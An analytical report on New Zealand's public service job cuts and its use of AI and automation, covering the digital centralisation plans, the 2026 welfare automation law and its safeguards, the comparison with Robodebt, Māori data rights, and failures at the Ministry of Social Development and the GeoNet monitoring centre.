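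The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* sets out 16 initiatives, which Collins agreed to in late 2025. Agencies would get a central hub for sharing AI tools, a safe environment for testing them, and a standard method for checking their risks. The public would get an AI assistant for finding government information. The programme also included masterclasses for the top three tiers of managers, refreshed training for practitioners, and a marketplace of training suppliers.

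The published programme lists what each initiative should deliver, but it gives no budget, no timetable within the period to 2027 and no target for how many people to train. Singapore requires all 150,000 of its public servants to take AI training. Fitzsimons was wrong if she meant that the government had no plan for AI, but a department could not have used the programme to work out when its staff would be ready to manage with fewer people.

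### The plan to centralise technology

Ministers had a more detailed plan for government technology as a whole. Departments had long bought their own systems, so many paid separately for software that did the same job. In August 2025 the Cabinet agreed that the Government Chief Digital Officer would lead decisions on digital investment and purchasing across government. In December it endorsed a design in which groups of agencies, called clusters, would share systems without having to merge. An agency might share payroll software with one group and case-management software with another.

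The Cabinet also agreed to move most of the digital officer's work from the Department of Internal Affairs to the Public Service Commission, nearer the centre of government. The GDDA started there on 1 April 2026. The Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government* (2026) lists its duties, including setting strategy and standards, leading investment decisions for most agencies, developing digital skills and running some systems for other agencies. Roche took on the chief digital officer's job while the Commission looked for a permanent head. By June 2028, the government wanted ten clusters under way and a 15% cut in agencies' planned digital spending.

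Collins expected much larger savings eventually. In Scoop's *Public Service Digital Transformation Accelerates*, she said that central investment and purchasing could save up to $3.9 billion, or 30% of the $13 billion the public sector expected to spend on technology over five years. The forecasts she had taken to the Cabinet showed slower savings.

| By the end of | Forecast total savings |
|---|---|
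| Year three (mid-2028) | $200 million to $330 million |
| Year seven | $2.3 billion to $3.7 billion |
| Year ten | $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion |

Even the highest forecast does not reach $3.9 billion by year seven. Collins did say "up to", and she may have been applying a percentage to planned spending, whereas the Cabinet forecasts allowed for the time needed to replace systems. But the slower Cabinet forecasts are the relevant ones for the job cuts. Willis needed $2.4 billion from agency budgets over four years, and the digital plan was forecast to have saved at most $330 million by mid-2028, across a wider group of organisations.

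Collins told Cabinet that most of the early savings would be avoided costs, meaning money that agencies had planned to spend and now would not. Some of the planned projects had no funding yet, so cancelling them would reduce future spending but wouldn't free up any money for a department to cover a 5% budget cut.

### The modelling behind the savings

The consulting firm PwC built the savings model for the digital officer. The Public Service Commission (2026) released slides explaining the model's main inputs, which came from a 2024 survey. Agencies gave their spending in broad ranges, and the modellers used the middle of each range. Some agencies did not answer, and because the data was anonymous, the modellers could not tell which ones were missing or what share of the public service the survey covered.

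They then assumed that 46 agencies would form 15 clusters, each with a single system for standard jobs such as personnel and finance. They also assumed a 50% reduction in centralised systems such as servers and storage, and that the government would carry out and fully fund the whole plan. This last assumption looks optimistic, because a Cabinet paper of September 2025 reported that 59% of core digital projects were behind schedule.

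The gaps in the data don't necessarily mean the savings estimate is too high. The modellers thought the missing agencies made current spending look lower than it was, which would leave more to save. Central buying through shared contracts had also saved about $907 million, or 13.5%, since 2017, according to the GDDA's own count in the Public Service Commission's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister*. Collins's 30% is more than twice that rate, though shared systems should save money that shared contracts can't.

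Nobody outside government can use the released slides to trace the savings from the survey to the Cabinet paper. The digital officer's staff changed the model after PwC handed it over, and the Commission says that the released stages of the modelling may not reconcile with each other or with the Cabinet paper. The Commission now describes the modelling as exploratory and indicative, but in November 2025 officials told Collins that work on merging three ministries had "tested and confirmed the validity of the model". None of this shows that the savings are wrong.

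The slides are also relevant to the union's charge about IT teams, because the modellers expected the government to spend less on IT staff. They applied a savings rate to staff costs, and a higher rate to the technology staff whom the changes would affect directly. An October 2025 update for Collins suggested that agencies below a certain size might lose their own IT function by a set date and get the service from a larger agency. Officials were therefore planning for fewer IT staff at least seven months before Willis announced the 55,000 target.

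### The rapid review

Soon after the GDDA moved to the Commission, Roche asked three outsiders to spend three weeks reviewing it. They were Adrian Littlewood, a former chief executive of Auckland Airport, Justin Gray, a former managing director of the IT company Datacom, and Matt Crockett, who had led large corporate reorganisations. Roche released their findings, known as the Digital Reset Plan, on 2 July 2026. According to the Public Service Commission (2026), he stressed that he was looking for faults in the system, not in the people working in it.

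The examples in *Delivering Digital Government* (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026) suggest that the waste ministers complained of was real. One large agency chose to build its own payments system when another already had a mature one. Two related agencies in the same building sought separate bids for new systems, with no plan to connect them, before somebody stopped the process. The GDDA was supposed to prevent such waste, but the reviewers found that it had only "paper mandates" and very little control over funding, design or purchasing. One agency said it had negotiated a better deal with a major supplier than the GDDA had obtained for the whole government.

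The GDDA cost $42 million a year and had 170 staff. The reviewers thought it had too many people for its core duties and too little expertise. That weakens the union's case, because it suggests that the number of digital staff is a poor measure of how well a government can introduce AI.

But the reviewers largely agreed with Fitzsimons about the roadmap. They wrote that the government had "AI activity rather than an AI strategy", and that many of the AI uses agencies had listed were duplicates. The national AI strategy of July 2025 contained no timetable or measurable results for the government's own use of AI. Suppliers told the reviewers that agencies were working out how to use AI on their own, whereas Australia's central digital agency had an AI branch of more than 20 people. The reviewers even found that the AI scribe in emergency departments, Willis's main example, had come about "in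 spite of institutional settings, not because of them".

Three weeks of interviews is a thin basis for some of these judgements, and suppliers have an obvious interest in the government buying more AI. The reviewers also used the 2025 count, when a fifth of AI uses were in operation. By the 2026 count, nearly a third were. But the Commissioner himself had ordered the review, so ministers could not easily dismiss its criticism as the union's politics.

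The reviewers proposed a smaller GDDA staffed by experts. It would set strategy and technical standards, check other agencies' projects and negotiate the largest contracts, while other agencies built and ran the systems. Officials at Australia's digital agency had told them that having one agency do both would "guarantee failure", although Britain and Singapore both keep a central delivery team. The reviewers also wanted one agency to take charge of AI for the whole government, and advised having the organisation and money in place "before committing publicly to an aggressive technology improvement agenda" with big short-term results. Willis had made a very similar commitment six weeks before Roche published the advice.

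### The proposal to cut the GDDA

On 11 November 2026, four days after the election and with a caretaker government in office, the Commission told GDDA staff that it proposed to cut the unit's permanent roles from 158 to 113 (28%) and its fixed-term roles from 14 to one. The union released the details, which News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026) reported. Since 24 of the permanent roles were vacant, the net loss would be 21 filled permanent jobs. The Commission's corporate team, which covers finance, communications and IT, would gain 18 roles.

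Under the proposal, the GDDA would advise other agencies instead of delivering services, a change that closely follows the reviewers' advice. The Commission would close the team that supports several public websites, including govt.nz, the government's main site for the public, and jobs.govt.nz, where agencies advertise vacancies. It would also close the GDDA's Māori digital unit and spread the work across the Commission. Fitzsimons had warned in June about Māori control of data, and the chief digital officer has a formal agreement on digital matters with a group of iwi (tribal) leaders. The proposal would leave that agreement in place but remove the team most obviously suited to looking after it.

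Speaking for the union, Duane Leo objected to the timing of the cut and called it "incredibly short-sighted". He said the cut would mean losing experience the next government would need for its digital strategy. In *PSC proposes slashing team responsible for public sector’s digital capability*, the PSA called it irresponsible to make such a cut while the government was driving digital transformation.

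Leo's most practical objection was that the proposal did not make clear who would keep supporting the websites, or how. The reviewers had wanted the GDDA to stop running services, but had also told the government to find the right host agency for each one. They had also wanted the GDDA to recruit specialists, and listed a failure to attract them among the main risks. Whether cutting 45 roles makes the unit more expert depends on whom the Commission keeps and hires.

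The Commission had not published a response when News Wire reported the proposal on 14 November. Consultation closed on 2 December, and the Commission does not expect to have the final structure in place until mid-April 2027.

### Would shared systems need fewer IT staff?

The GDDA is one unit, and Fitzsimons had spoken of IT teams in general. The union says health services lost 1,000 data and digital staff. Those losses are not part of the planned cuts, but they could hold back the use of AI where it might save the most. The reviewers found that Health NZ could not report its true number of staff or of junior doctors, and cited the Treasury's view that technology in health offered the country its biggest lasting gain.

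The union has an older example from the core public service in Scoop's *Govt Guts The Very Agency Helping The Public Service Deliver Better Outcomes*. The Commission, told to reduce its spending by 7.5%, had proposed cutting 24 roles, some of them in IT. That is a small number, and Fitzsimons overstated her evidence by calling it "gutting".

Collins had already given the Cabinet the best reply to the charge, which was that she expected savings from maintaining fewer systems and combining IT functions. If 15 payroll systems replace 46, the government needs fewer people to update them, fix them and negotiate with their suppliers, so keeping all the present staff would waste money.

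This is a good argument about the government's long-term goal, but a weaker one about the next three years. Until a cluster has moved to its new system, IT staff have to keep the old ones running, transfer the records and train everyone else. The Commission told Goldsmith in April that shared systems might "cost more or take longer in the short term". Collins forecasts that most of the savings will come after mid-2028, and Willis wants the staff cuts finished by mid-2029. A department that loses its IT staff too early may have to hire consultants to replace them, as one agency did when it could not get the help it needed from the GDDA.

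The reviewers described two successful projects that support different approaches. Inland Revenue spent about $1.5 billion over several years, retired more than 400 old applications and saved $500 million in administration. The reviewers credited this partly to stable funding and a skilled in-house team, supplemented by outside partners. Kāinga Ora, the state housing agency, found cheaper ways of working before its new systems arrived and used the savings to pay for a technology upgrade of about $170 million. Its example supports Roche's view that savings can come first, but Willis had already committed the savings from departments to other spending.

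The reply is also more convincing for the GDDA than for the departments. If the GDDA stops building and running systems, other agencies will have to do that work, and they will need strong IT teams. But most of those agencies' budgets are shrinking too, and IT is part of the back office, which ministers most want to cut. The reviewers had recommended closing gaps in agencies' digital skills while narrowing the GDDA's role.

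AI itself could reduce the problem. The reviewers suggested using it to help write software, and current coding agents could make the move to new systems much faster than it was at Inland Revenue. Departments would still need people who know the old payroll system well enough to notice when the new one pays someone the wrong amount.

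## Should computers decide who gets a welfare benefit?

Even a department with all the IT staff it needs could be wrong to let a computer make certain decisions. Paul Henderson and Thomas Scrimgeour tried to work out where the limits should lie in *Algorithmic Government*, the Maxim Institute paper that prompted the union's June statement. They want New Zealand to use AI to make the state faster and more capable, as long as the law, public institutions and human responsibility remain intact. They drew on laws, strategies and research from New Zealand and five other countries, but did no interviews and took no measurements. Their paper is therefore an argument about how governments should use AI, with little evidence on how any New Zealand system performs.

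Henderson and Scrimgeour expect AI to help most with internal administration and services to the public. They see the strongest argument for early use in "case processing", which includes checking eligibility, summarising files and sending standard letters. They cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that governments could save up to 35% of their costs in such areas over ten years, but warn that this doesn't prove every agency would.

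They fear what they call "post-democratic drift", in which real decisions move from people to systems that the public can't inspect, without anyone having chosen this. An agency might first let AI sort applications, then rank them, then recommend answers, until officials approve whatever it recommends. The country would still have elections and ministers, but a person refused help might find nobody who could explain why.

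They propose a public register showing what each government AI system is for, how much it does on its own and who answers for it. Contracts would give agencies the right to inspect a supplier's model, which they need to do to explain its decisions, and to move it elsewhere, so that they don't have to accept whatever the supplier changes. Agencies would also have to audit every system to see whether it affects Māori rights or interests.

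### Why a human check can fail

Governments often answer fears about AI by promising that a person will check its work. Henderson and Scrimgeour doubt that this is enough, because of "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine even when there are signs that it is wrong. In a benefit office, an official with a long queue might see a recommendation to decline. Agreeing would take one click, while disagreeing would mean reading the whole file and writing down reasons. If the official agreed and the decision was wrong, some of the blame would fall on the system.

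Henderson and Scrimgeour take their account of this bias from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose own results were less alarming. In their experiments in the Netherlands, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, but civil servants in a later experiment did not. The civil servants may have been more careful because of a scandal shortly before the experiment, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

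Making officials record their own judgement first, as Henderson and Scrimgeour propose for important decisions, should reduce it. But an official who has to form an independent view of a case can't check it in a tenth of the usual time, so the safeguard uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save. It also depends on the official's judgement being worth having, and Henderson and Scrimgeour admit that people may soon be unable to follow a system's reasoning or improve on it. If so, a human decision-maker would still give the claimant somebody to hold responsible, but wouldn't necessarily make the decision more accurate.

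### How the union used the paper

Fitzsimons quoted the paper's principle that AI should assist, not replace, human judgement in decisions about people's rights. She also quoted its support for higher productivity, so she did not present it as a case against AI. But she left out that Henderson and Scrimgeour put eligibility checks among the most promising early uses, which is the part that helps ministers most.

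The PSA also misquoted the paper. Henderson and Scrimgeour asked whether AI could lead to a government that is "formally democratic" but shaped in substance by systems that people supervise without really controlling. The union's statement said "formerly democratic" instead. This was probably a typing error, but it changes the meaning from a country that still holds elections to one that has stopped being a democracy. The union also introduced the line with "As the report states", although Henderson and Scrimgeour had offered it as a scenario to examine.

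### What the welfare law allows

Ministers introduced the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, the law Fitzsimons had in mind, on 29 May 2026, and Parliament passed it the same day. There were no committee hearings or public submissions, according to *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, an article by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) dates the royal assent to 4 June, the day of the union's statement.

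The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) proposed introducing the bill in August 2025, eleven months before it was due to take effect. Ministers introduced it nine months later than proposed but kept the start date of 1 July 2026. The Otago Daily Times editorial *AI needs scrutiny* called the urgency high-handed and said the reason for it was unclear.

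Since 2023 the ministry had been allowed to automate decisions only on listed subjects, at first the treatment of some child support payments. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced and published by New Zealand Legislation, removes that list. The ministry can now approve an automated system to make "any decision" under any law it administers, including the law on state pensions, and under assistance programmes not set out in legislation.

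The Ministry of Social Development's stated plans are much narrower than this power. *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the ministry's disclosure statement for the bill, describes three uses.

| Review | What the system does without staff | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular check of a claimant's circumstances | Continues the benefit if the claimant confirms that nothing has changed; suspends it if the claimant doesn't reply | From 1 July 2026, in stages |
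| Medical evidence | Accepts certain new certificates if they show no change; suspends the benefit if no evidence arrives | 30 November 2026 |
| Child turning 18 | Removes the child from the caregiver's payments unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and in education | 4 September 2026 |

The ministry was already using computers to start reviews and to suspend and cancel payments, under powers that officials could use at their discretion. It blacked out its explanation of what was wrong with this, on the grounds that it was legal advice. The Labour MP Helen White complained that the redaction made it very difficult to know what problem the bill was meant to solve, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry probably doubted that a computer could lawfully exercise an official's discretion. An earlier briefing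 to the minister, the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025), had recommended a general power to give "clear legislative authority" for automation.

### Fixed rules or AI?

Ministers said that the systems would follow fixed rules. Scott Simpson, the National MP who introduced the bill, promised automation for "simple, rules based decisions". Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), the ministry's explanation for claimants, defines these as decisions made on set criteria, without discretion. It also says that the systems are not generative AI, as Louise Upston, the social development minister, had said earlier.

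That seems to be an accurate description of the three reviews, but the law doesn't require it. The bill refers to an "automated electronic system" without limiting the technology. The ministry must follow its own Automated Decision-Making Standard. The current version, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) on 7 May, covers both known rules and patterns that a computer finds by machine learning. It also sets conditions for automating decisions that call for judgement, so the ministry has at least allowed for that possibility. The previous version, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023), mentioned "machine learning or Artificial Intelligence". The ministry has since dropped "or Artificial Intelligence", but this makes little difference because machine learning is a form of AI.

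Critics were therefore right that the law lets AI decide benefits, but they were wrong about its first uses, which follow fixed rules. A later government could switch to machine learning by approving a new system under the standard, without going back to Parliament.

### The safeguards and the people who doubted them

The law imposes some conditions. The ministry must control any system it uses and be satisfied that the system is reasonably reliable. A person must always be available to make the decision instead. Staff can replace an automated decision with one that is better for the claimant, and claimants keep the rights of review and appeal they would have had if an official had decided. Depending on the issue, they can go to a benefits review committee, an appeal authority, a medical board or the courts. Under the standard, people must also review any automated decision that a claimant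 challenges, and must have the power to correct it.

The bill also requires the standard to cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. The ministry must consult the Human Rights Commission on the standard, as well as the Privacy Commissioner. The ministry strengthened its oversight of automation after a committee that advises on the design of laws warned it about the risks of such a broad power.

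The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the extra safeguards but "remains concerned" about the general power, according to the ministry's disclosure statement. The office had raised similar concerns about an earlier welfare bill. In its submission on that bill (Privacy Commissioner, 2025), deputy commissioner Liz MacPherson accepted that automation could save money but warned of inaccurate, biased and unexplainable decisions, risks that New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't expressly address. She also asked the ministry to finish reviewing its standard before automation expanded on 1 July 2025, but the revised standard came out ten months after that date.

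Officials had considered stronger protections and rejected them. They chose not to list each automated process in law because updating the list would be a burden. They also chose not to have outsiders check whether the ministry follows its standard, citing the cost and a shortage of people with the right skills. Their reasons are understandable, but these decisions leave the ministry to write the standard, approve systems under it and check its own compliance.

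### Would automation replace staff?

Upston said that the law would reduce delays, errors and unnecessary debt and free staff to help people. Labour's Ingrid Leary said in the debate that automation was the government's way of replacing staff who could lose their jobs after the Budget. The dates suggest that replacing staff was not the law's original purpose, since officials finished their main analysis in February 2025, fifteen months before Willis announced her target.

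Officials' estimates do show how much work simple automation can take over. Every winter the ministry automatically pays a heating supplement to more than 900,000 people. They calculated that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. They also estimated that automating one child support change had saved the ministry from hiring about 150 people. These are better examples for Willis than the AI scribe, because they come from a core department and involve whole tasks. But the ministry had already made those savings using conventional software, so it can't make them again to help reach 55,000.

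At least some of the plan's savings come from paying less in benefits. The ministry expects its automation package, which includes an earlier law on benefit reviews, to save $158 million over five years after running costs. Officials wrote that this forecast included savings from more eligibility checks, suspensions and cancellations. Within the 2026 bill, only the rule about children turning 18 saves money, about $20.5 million. Some people who lose payments will have been receiving too much, and the government is entitled to stop overpaying them. Others will still qualify but will have missed a letter, and the forecast doesn't show how much of the savings comes from each group.

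### One carer's review

The Unsupported Child's Benefit is paid to people, such as grandparents, who care for a child whose parents can't. On 1 July 2026 the ministry began using an automated system for regular reviews of this benefit, as it announced in another notice, the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026).

The ministry has to review her benefit at least once every 52 weeks. At least 20 working days before the deadline, it sends her a notice listing what she must confirm and warning that her payments will stop if she doesn't reply. The system checks whether she is exempt, for example because of a long hospital stay. If she confirms online that nothing has changed, the system continues her benefit and sets the next review date. This is quick for her, and no staff need to look at the case. If she reports a change, a staff member decides what it means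 for her payments.

Now suppose the notice goes to an old address and she doesn't reply. The system suspends the benefit, and the ministry must also stop most other payments she receives for the boy, though not childcare assistance or the allowance for disabled children. She could have asked the ministry for up to 20 more working days, but only before the deadline. If she still hasn't replied after eight weeks, the ministry must cancel the benefit from the date of the suspension, and she has to apply again.

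Her grandson may have been living with her the whole time. The system never assessed that, because it only had to establish whether she had replied. If she asks for a review, a person will look at her case and may find that the ministry didn't send the notice properly or that she was exempt. Otherwise the reviewer can do little to help, because by law the ministry "must" suspend the benefit of someone who fails to respond. An official deciding her case instead of the system would also have had to suspend her benefit. Officials admitted in their analysis that it is hard to separate the effects of automation from the effects of the rules it carries out.

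A caseworker could still help the grandmother by phoning her before the deadline. The ministry rejected having a person process every review because it couldn't employ enough staff. Scotland compromised by automating only decisions in the claimant's favour, according to Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making*, a notice archived in 2023. Under that approach, New Zealand's system could still continue the grandmother's benefit when she confirmed her details, but a person would have to look at her case before stopping the payments. The ministry would need staff only for the people who hadn't replied.

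Luxon compared the new law to airlines' adoption of electronic tickets, which the Otago Daily Times called "a curious comparison". It suits the automatic renewals reasonably well, since they save both sides some paperwork, but it suits the suspensions badly because a family can't pay its rent while it waits for the ministry to correct a mistake.

### What went wrong in Robodebt

Fitzsimons and several opposition MPs compared the law to Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Australia's welfare agency worked out people's benefits each fortnight from the earnings they reported. Robodebt checked those reports against the tax office's figures for their annual earnings. If the two didn't match and the claimant didn't produce payslips, sometimes from several years earlier, the system usually spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's real income in every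 fortnight.

A student might claim benefits for the first half of the year while earning nothing, then work for the second half at A$2,000 a fortnight. Her income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported nothing, and would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

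Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for records. The new system could send that many letters in a week, and left claimants to prove they owed nothing.

In 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one such debt had no proper legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

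A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging incomes this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention that the law would have to change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected that finding. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. 1News reported that the commission found the scheme had made people feel like criminals and had caused suicides.

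### How far does the comparison hold?

New Zealand's three automated reviews don't calculate past debts from average incomes, so they can't repeat Robodebt's basic error. They also have a legal basis. The ministry seems to have learned something from Australia, because it asked Parliament for clear authority. Australia was slower to do so. *Automated systems still grounded at Services Australia* reported that the Australian agency still lacked the legal authority to restart some of its automated claims processing 20 months after pausing it.

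The ministry already averages income in one small way. Under the 2023 rules, its system counts the child support a parent receives as income over the following four or five weeks. The law provides for this averaging, which covers about a month instead of a year.

In other respects the comparison with Robodebt is closer than ministers acknowledged. Robodebt used only data-matching and simple arithmetic, not AI, so the assurance that New Zealand's systems aren't generative AI doesn't distinguish them from it. Robodebt treated a missing reply as a reason to act against the claimant, as New Zealand's suspensions do. Both governments also budgeted for the savings before the systems went into use. The new law would let the ministry automate debt decisions later, although the ministry would have to show that the system was lawful, accurate and reasonably reliable.

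The royal commission recommended that governments using automated decisions give people a clear way to challenge them, explain in plain language how they work, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. New Zealand's standard meets the first two recommendations but not the third, and officials had rejected outside checks on compliance. Robodebt lasted for years partly because officials who doubted it were unable or unwilling to stop it, so this is the most serious gap. The union's comparison is a fair warning about the breadth of the power and the lack of independent scrutiny, but Fitzsimons went too far in saying the government was "charging down the same path".

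### Māori data and the Treaty

Fitzsimons's claim about Māori combines two arguments. The first is that a faulty welfare system will harm Māori more than others because they make up a larger share of benefit claimants than of the working-age population. The second, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate system, is that Māori have rights over how the government collects, keeps and uses information about them. Supporters of Māori data sovereignty base those rights on Te Tiriti o Waitangi.

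Fitzsimons could have drawn more support from the Maxim paper on the question of authority. Henderson and Scrimgeour accept that Treaty obligations are highly contested, but they treat them as a lasting constitutional limit on how the government uses AI. They also insist that claims to Māori data are Treaty rights and shouldn't be confused with general concerns about fairness between groups. Their proposed audits would trigger specific requirements for partnership with Māori whenever a system was found to affect Māori rights or interests. They cite the government's digital guidance, which describes Māori data as a taonga protected by the Treaty, so the union was using a description that officials had already accepted.

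The ministry didn't consult Māori about its specific proposals. It expected its use of automation to be consistent with the principles of the Treaty "on balance", because the standard requires it to put people back into any process whose bias it can't sufficiently reduce. But in February 2025 officials added that the Treaty principles of active protection and equity "may not be satisfied", since the system would treat all claimants alike. The disclosure statement that MPs received with the bill leaves out this qualification but repeats the rest of the passage almost word for word.

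The bill doesn't fill the gap. The standard must cover seven topics, and the Treaty isn't one of them. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. It can also consult Māori organisations but doesn't have to.

In Parliament, Oriini Kaipara of Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori interests, said people had heard promises of safeguards before. She said the ministry had unlawfully pursued beneficiaries for debts and that Māori had been sanctioned disproportionately. "Technology isn't neutral when the system itself is unequal," she said. Her examples matter for machine learning because a system trained on past decisions can repeat their unfairness. Even a fixed rule, which doesn't learn from past decisions, can harm one group more if, for example, people in that group move house more often and miss more letters.

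The ministry's best reply is that automation can also help Māori claimants. It cited research in which young Māori mothers described the stress and stigma of asking for support face to face. People who get the winter heating payment automatically don't have to ask anyone for it. The government's broader response is its 2024 instruction to departments to target services by need and not by ethnicity. On that view, a fair system should treat every claimant alike. This answers the argument about equal treatment but not the claim that Māori should have a say over their own data.

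Neither side has shown how the new reviews affect Māori. The standard requires the ministry to monitor its automated systems for bias. The most useful figures it could publish would be the shares of Māori and of other claimants whose benefits the system suspends, and how many in each group later turn out to have been entitled to them.

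## Have services suffered where jobs have gone?

The regular benefit reviews, which ministers wanted to automate, went badly in their first months. On 15 October 2026 the PSA listed them among the services that it said the government's cuts had damaged or would damage. The list also included the national earthquake and tsunami monitoring centre, which had just closed twice, as well as Inland Revenue and the new Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport (MCERT), which were both still planning cuts.

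### Benefits stopped by mistake

The union wrote that cutting hundreds of jobs at the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had led to 6,270 pensioners missing their winter energy payments and 14,450 people wrongly losing benefits. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) puts the first figure at 16,270, so the union seems to have dropped a digit. The second figure matches the ministry's count, but some of those people had their benefits restored before the next payment was due and so lost nothing.

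| Payments suspended | People | Amount owed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter energy payments to pensioners and veterans | 16,270 | up to $301 for a single person | gap in the law |
| Main benefits | 2,460 | $390 on average | backlog |
| Supplementary help, such as with rent | 11,990 | $140 on average | backlog |

All of these errors came from annual checks that began in March 2026 under a law passed the year before. The ministry has to check about 330,000 people a year, and it suspends payments to anyone who doesn't return the form in time.

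A pensioner who also gets help with her rent would receive one of these forms. If she didn't return it, the ministry would suspend the rent help, as Parliament intended. But the law had no clause protecting her winter energy payment, so that stopped too. More staff processing forms would not have prevented this, because the ministry was applying the law as written. One staff member questioned it on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). Other front-line staff and claimants kept asking for three months, and each time the ministry answered that the system was working as the law required. Its senior leaders did not learn the problem's full extent until 13 August.

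Staffing had more to do with the backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, which staff would have to assess, but about 80% did. Fewer than half of the replies came online, and a fault in the ministry's email alerts led more people to phone. Some people returned their forms on time but lost their payments because staff had not yet processed the forms.

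The ministry did not have enough people for the work, but it blamed a bad forecast rather than job cuts. It was investigating itself and had little reason to criticise cuts that its own leaders had made, although an independent director reviewed the findings. Labour said in *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) that the review had made clear that the root cause was rushed law-making and "up to 700 jobs cut". The ministry's summary of the findings supports the claim about rushed law-making but does not mention the job cuts.

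The Public Service Commission's *Agency Change Activity as at 21 May 2024* (2024) put the ministry's job losses at 713 people since December 2023, including those from a restructure then under way. But the ministry later started to grow again, adding 309 posts in the year to June 2026, which includes the first four months of the checks. By then it had roughly 9,000 posts, about a third more than in 2017. The people who left in 2024 might have shortened the queue if they had processed claims, but neither Labour nor the union has said how many of them did that work.

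Software played a smaller part. The explanatory note to the 2025 bill said automated decisions would handle parts of the checks and free up front-line staff, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Many of the suspensions may therefore have been automated, but the only technical fault the ministry reported was in the email alerts. In August, Fitzsimons blamed complex laws passed under urgency and handed to a depleted workforce. That fits the evidence better than the union's position by October, when it blamed the job cuts alone.

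The 80% figure also weakens the case that automation will save staff time. The automated review can renew a benefit by itself only when the claimant confirms that nothing has changed, and only about one in five could do so. MSD expects later rounds to take less work because its records will be more up to date, which seems reasonable. In some other areas, MSD is removing automation. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reports that staff will have a larger role in some food and dental grants and in repeat applications for temporary support.

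### The earthquake centre

Analysts at the National Geohazards Monitoring Centre normally watch for earthquakes, tsunamis, eruptions and landslides around the clock. The centre closed for eight hours from 2pm on Friday 9 October, and again overnight from 10pm on 12 October. Its operator, Earth Sciences New Zealand, agreed with the union about the immediate cause of the first closure. Bruce Girdwood, who manages the centre's operations, said there were not enough staff to run it safely, as News Wire's *GeoNet quake and tsunami monitoring centre closes for eight hours* (2026) reported.

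Automated systems kept detecting earthquakes during that closure, and specialists were on call for anything serious. But the systems sometimes put an earthquake in the wrong place, producing what the centre calls "ghost quakes". In an introduction to the centre on the website of GeoNet, the monitoring network it belongs to, Garlick wrote that analysts reviewed every earthquake on the public list and could give the best location and size within minutes. Without them, the arrangement was similar to the one before the centre opened in 2018, when scientists were on call from home. GeoNet recorded no moderately felt earthquakes during the first closure, so the closure probably did no harm that time.

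The shortage began with a 2024 plan by GNS Science, which then ran the centre, to cut its team of 20 analysts by a quarter. The chief executive, Chelydra Percy, told RNZ (2025) that the changes to GeoNet were in line with reduced funding. Teams of four would become teams of three, while every shift still needed at least two people. Fitzsimons warned in June 2025 that the centre would probably have to close when somebody was ill.

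Simple arithmetic supports that warning. If each analyst is unavailable for one shift in ten, a team of four would have fewer than two people on about one shift in 270, and a team of three on about one in 36. Managers can borrow people from other teams, which makes closures rarer for both teams, but a smaller workforce leaves fewer people to borrow.

The union's funding figures are less consistent. Fitzsimons first said the centre had lost $4 million. Three days later, the PSA said in *Geohazard centre goes dark again* (2026) that funding had fallen by a third to $24 million, which would mean a loss of $12 million. The $24 million may cover all of GeoNet, since it is a lot for 15 analysts. The staffing figures agree with each other and with what GNS had planned.

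This is the union's best example of job cuts stopping a service, because the employer gave the same explanation and the union had predicted the result sixteen months earlier. It is weaker evidence about the May plan, because Earth Sciences New Zealand is a Crown research organisation outside the core public service and the cuts date from earlier budgets. In the comments RNZ and News Wire reported, neither Percy nor Girdwood suggested that AI would replace the missing analysts.

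### The new ministry

On 14 October MCERT's chief executive, Jeremy Lightfoot, proposed cutting the ministry's roles by 24%, from 1,675 to 1,275, by April 2027. Tilo (2026) reported in *Newly launched ministry proposes to cut 400 jobs* that 365 of the roles were already vacant. The ministry would therefore employ only about 35 fewer people than it did in October.

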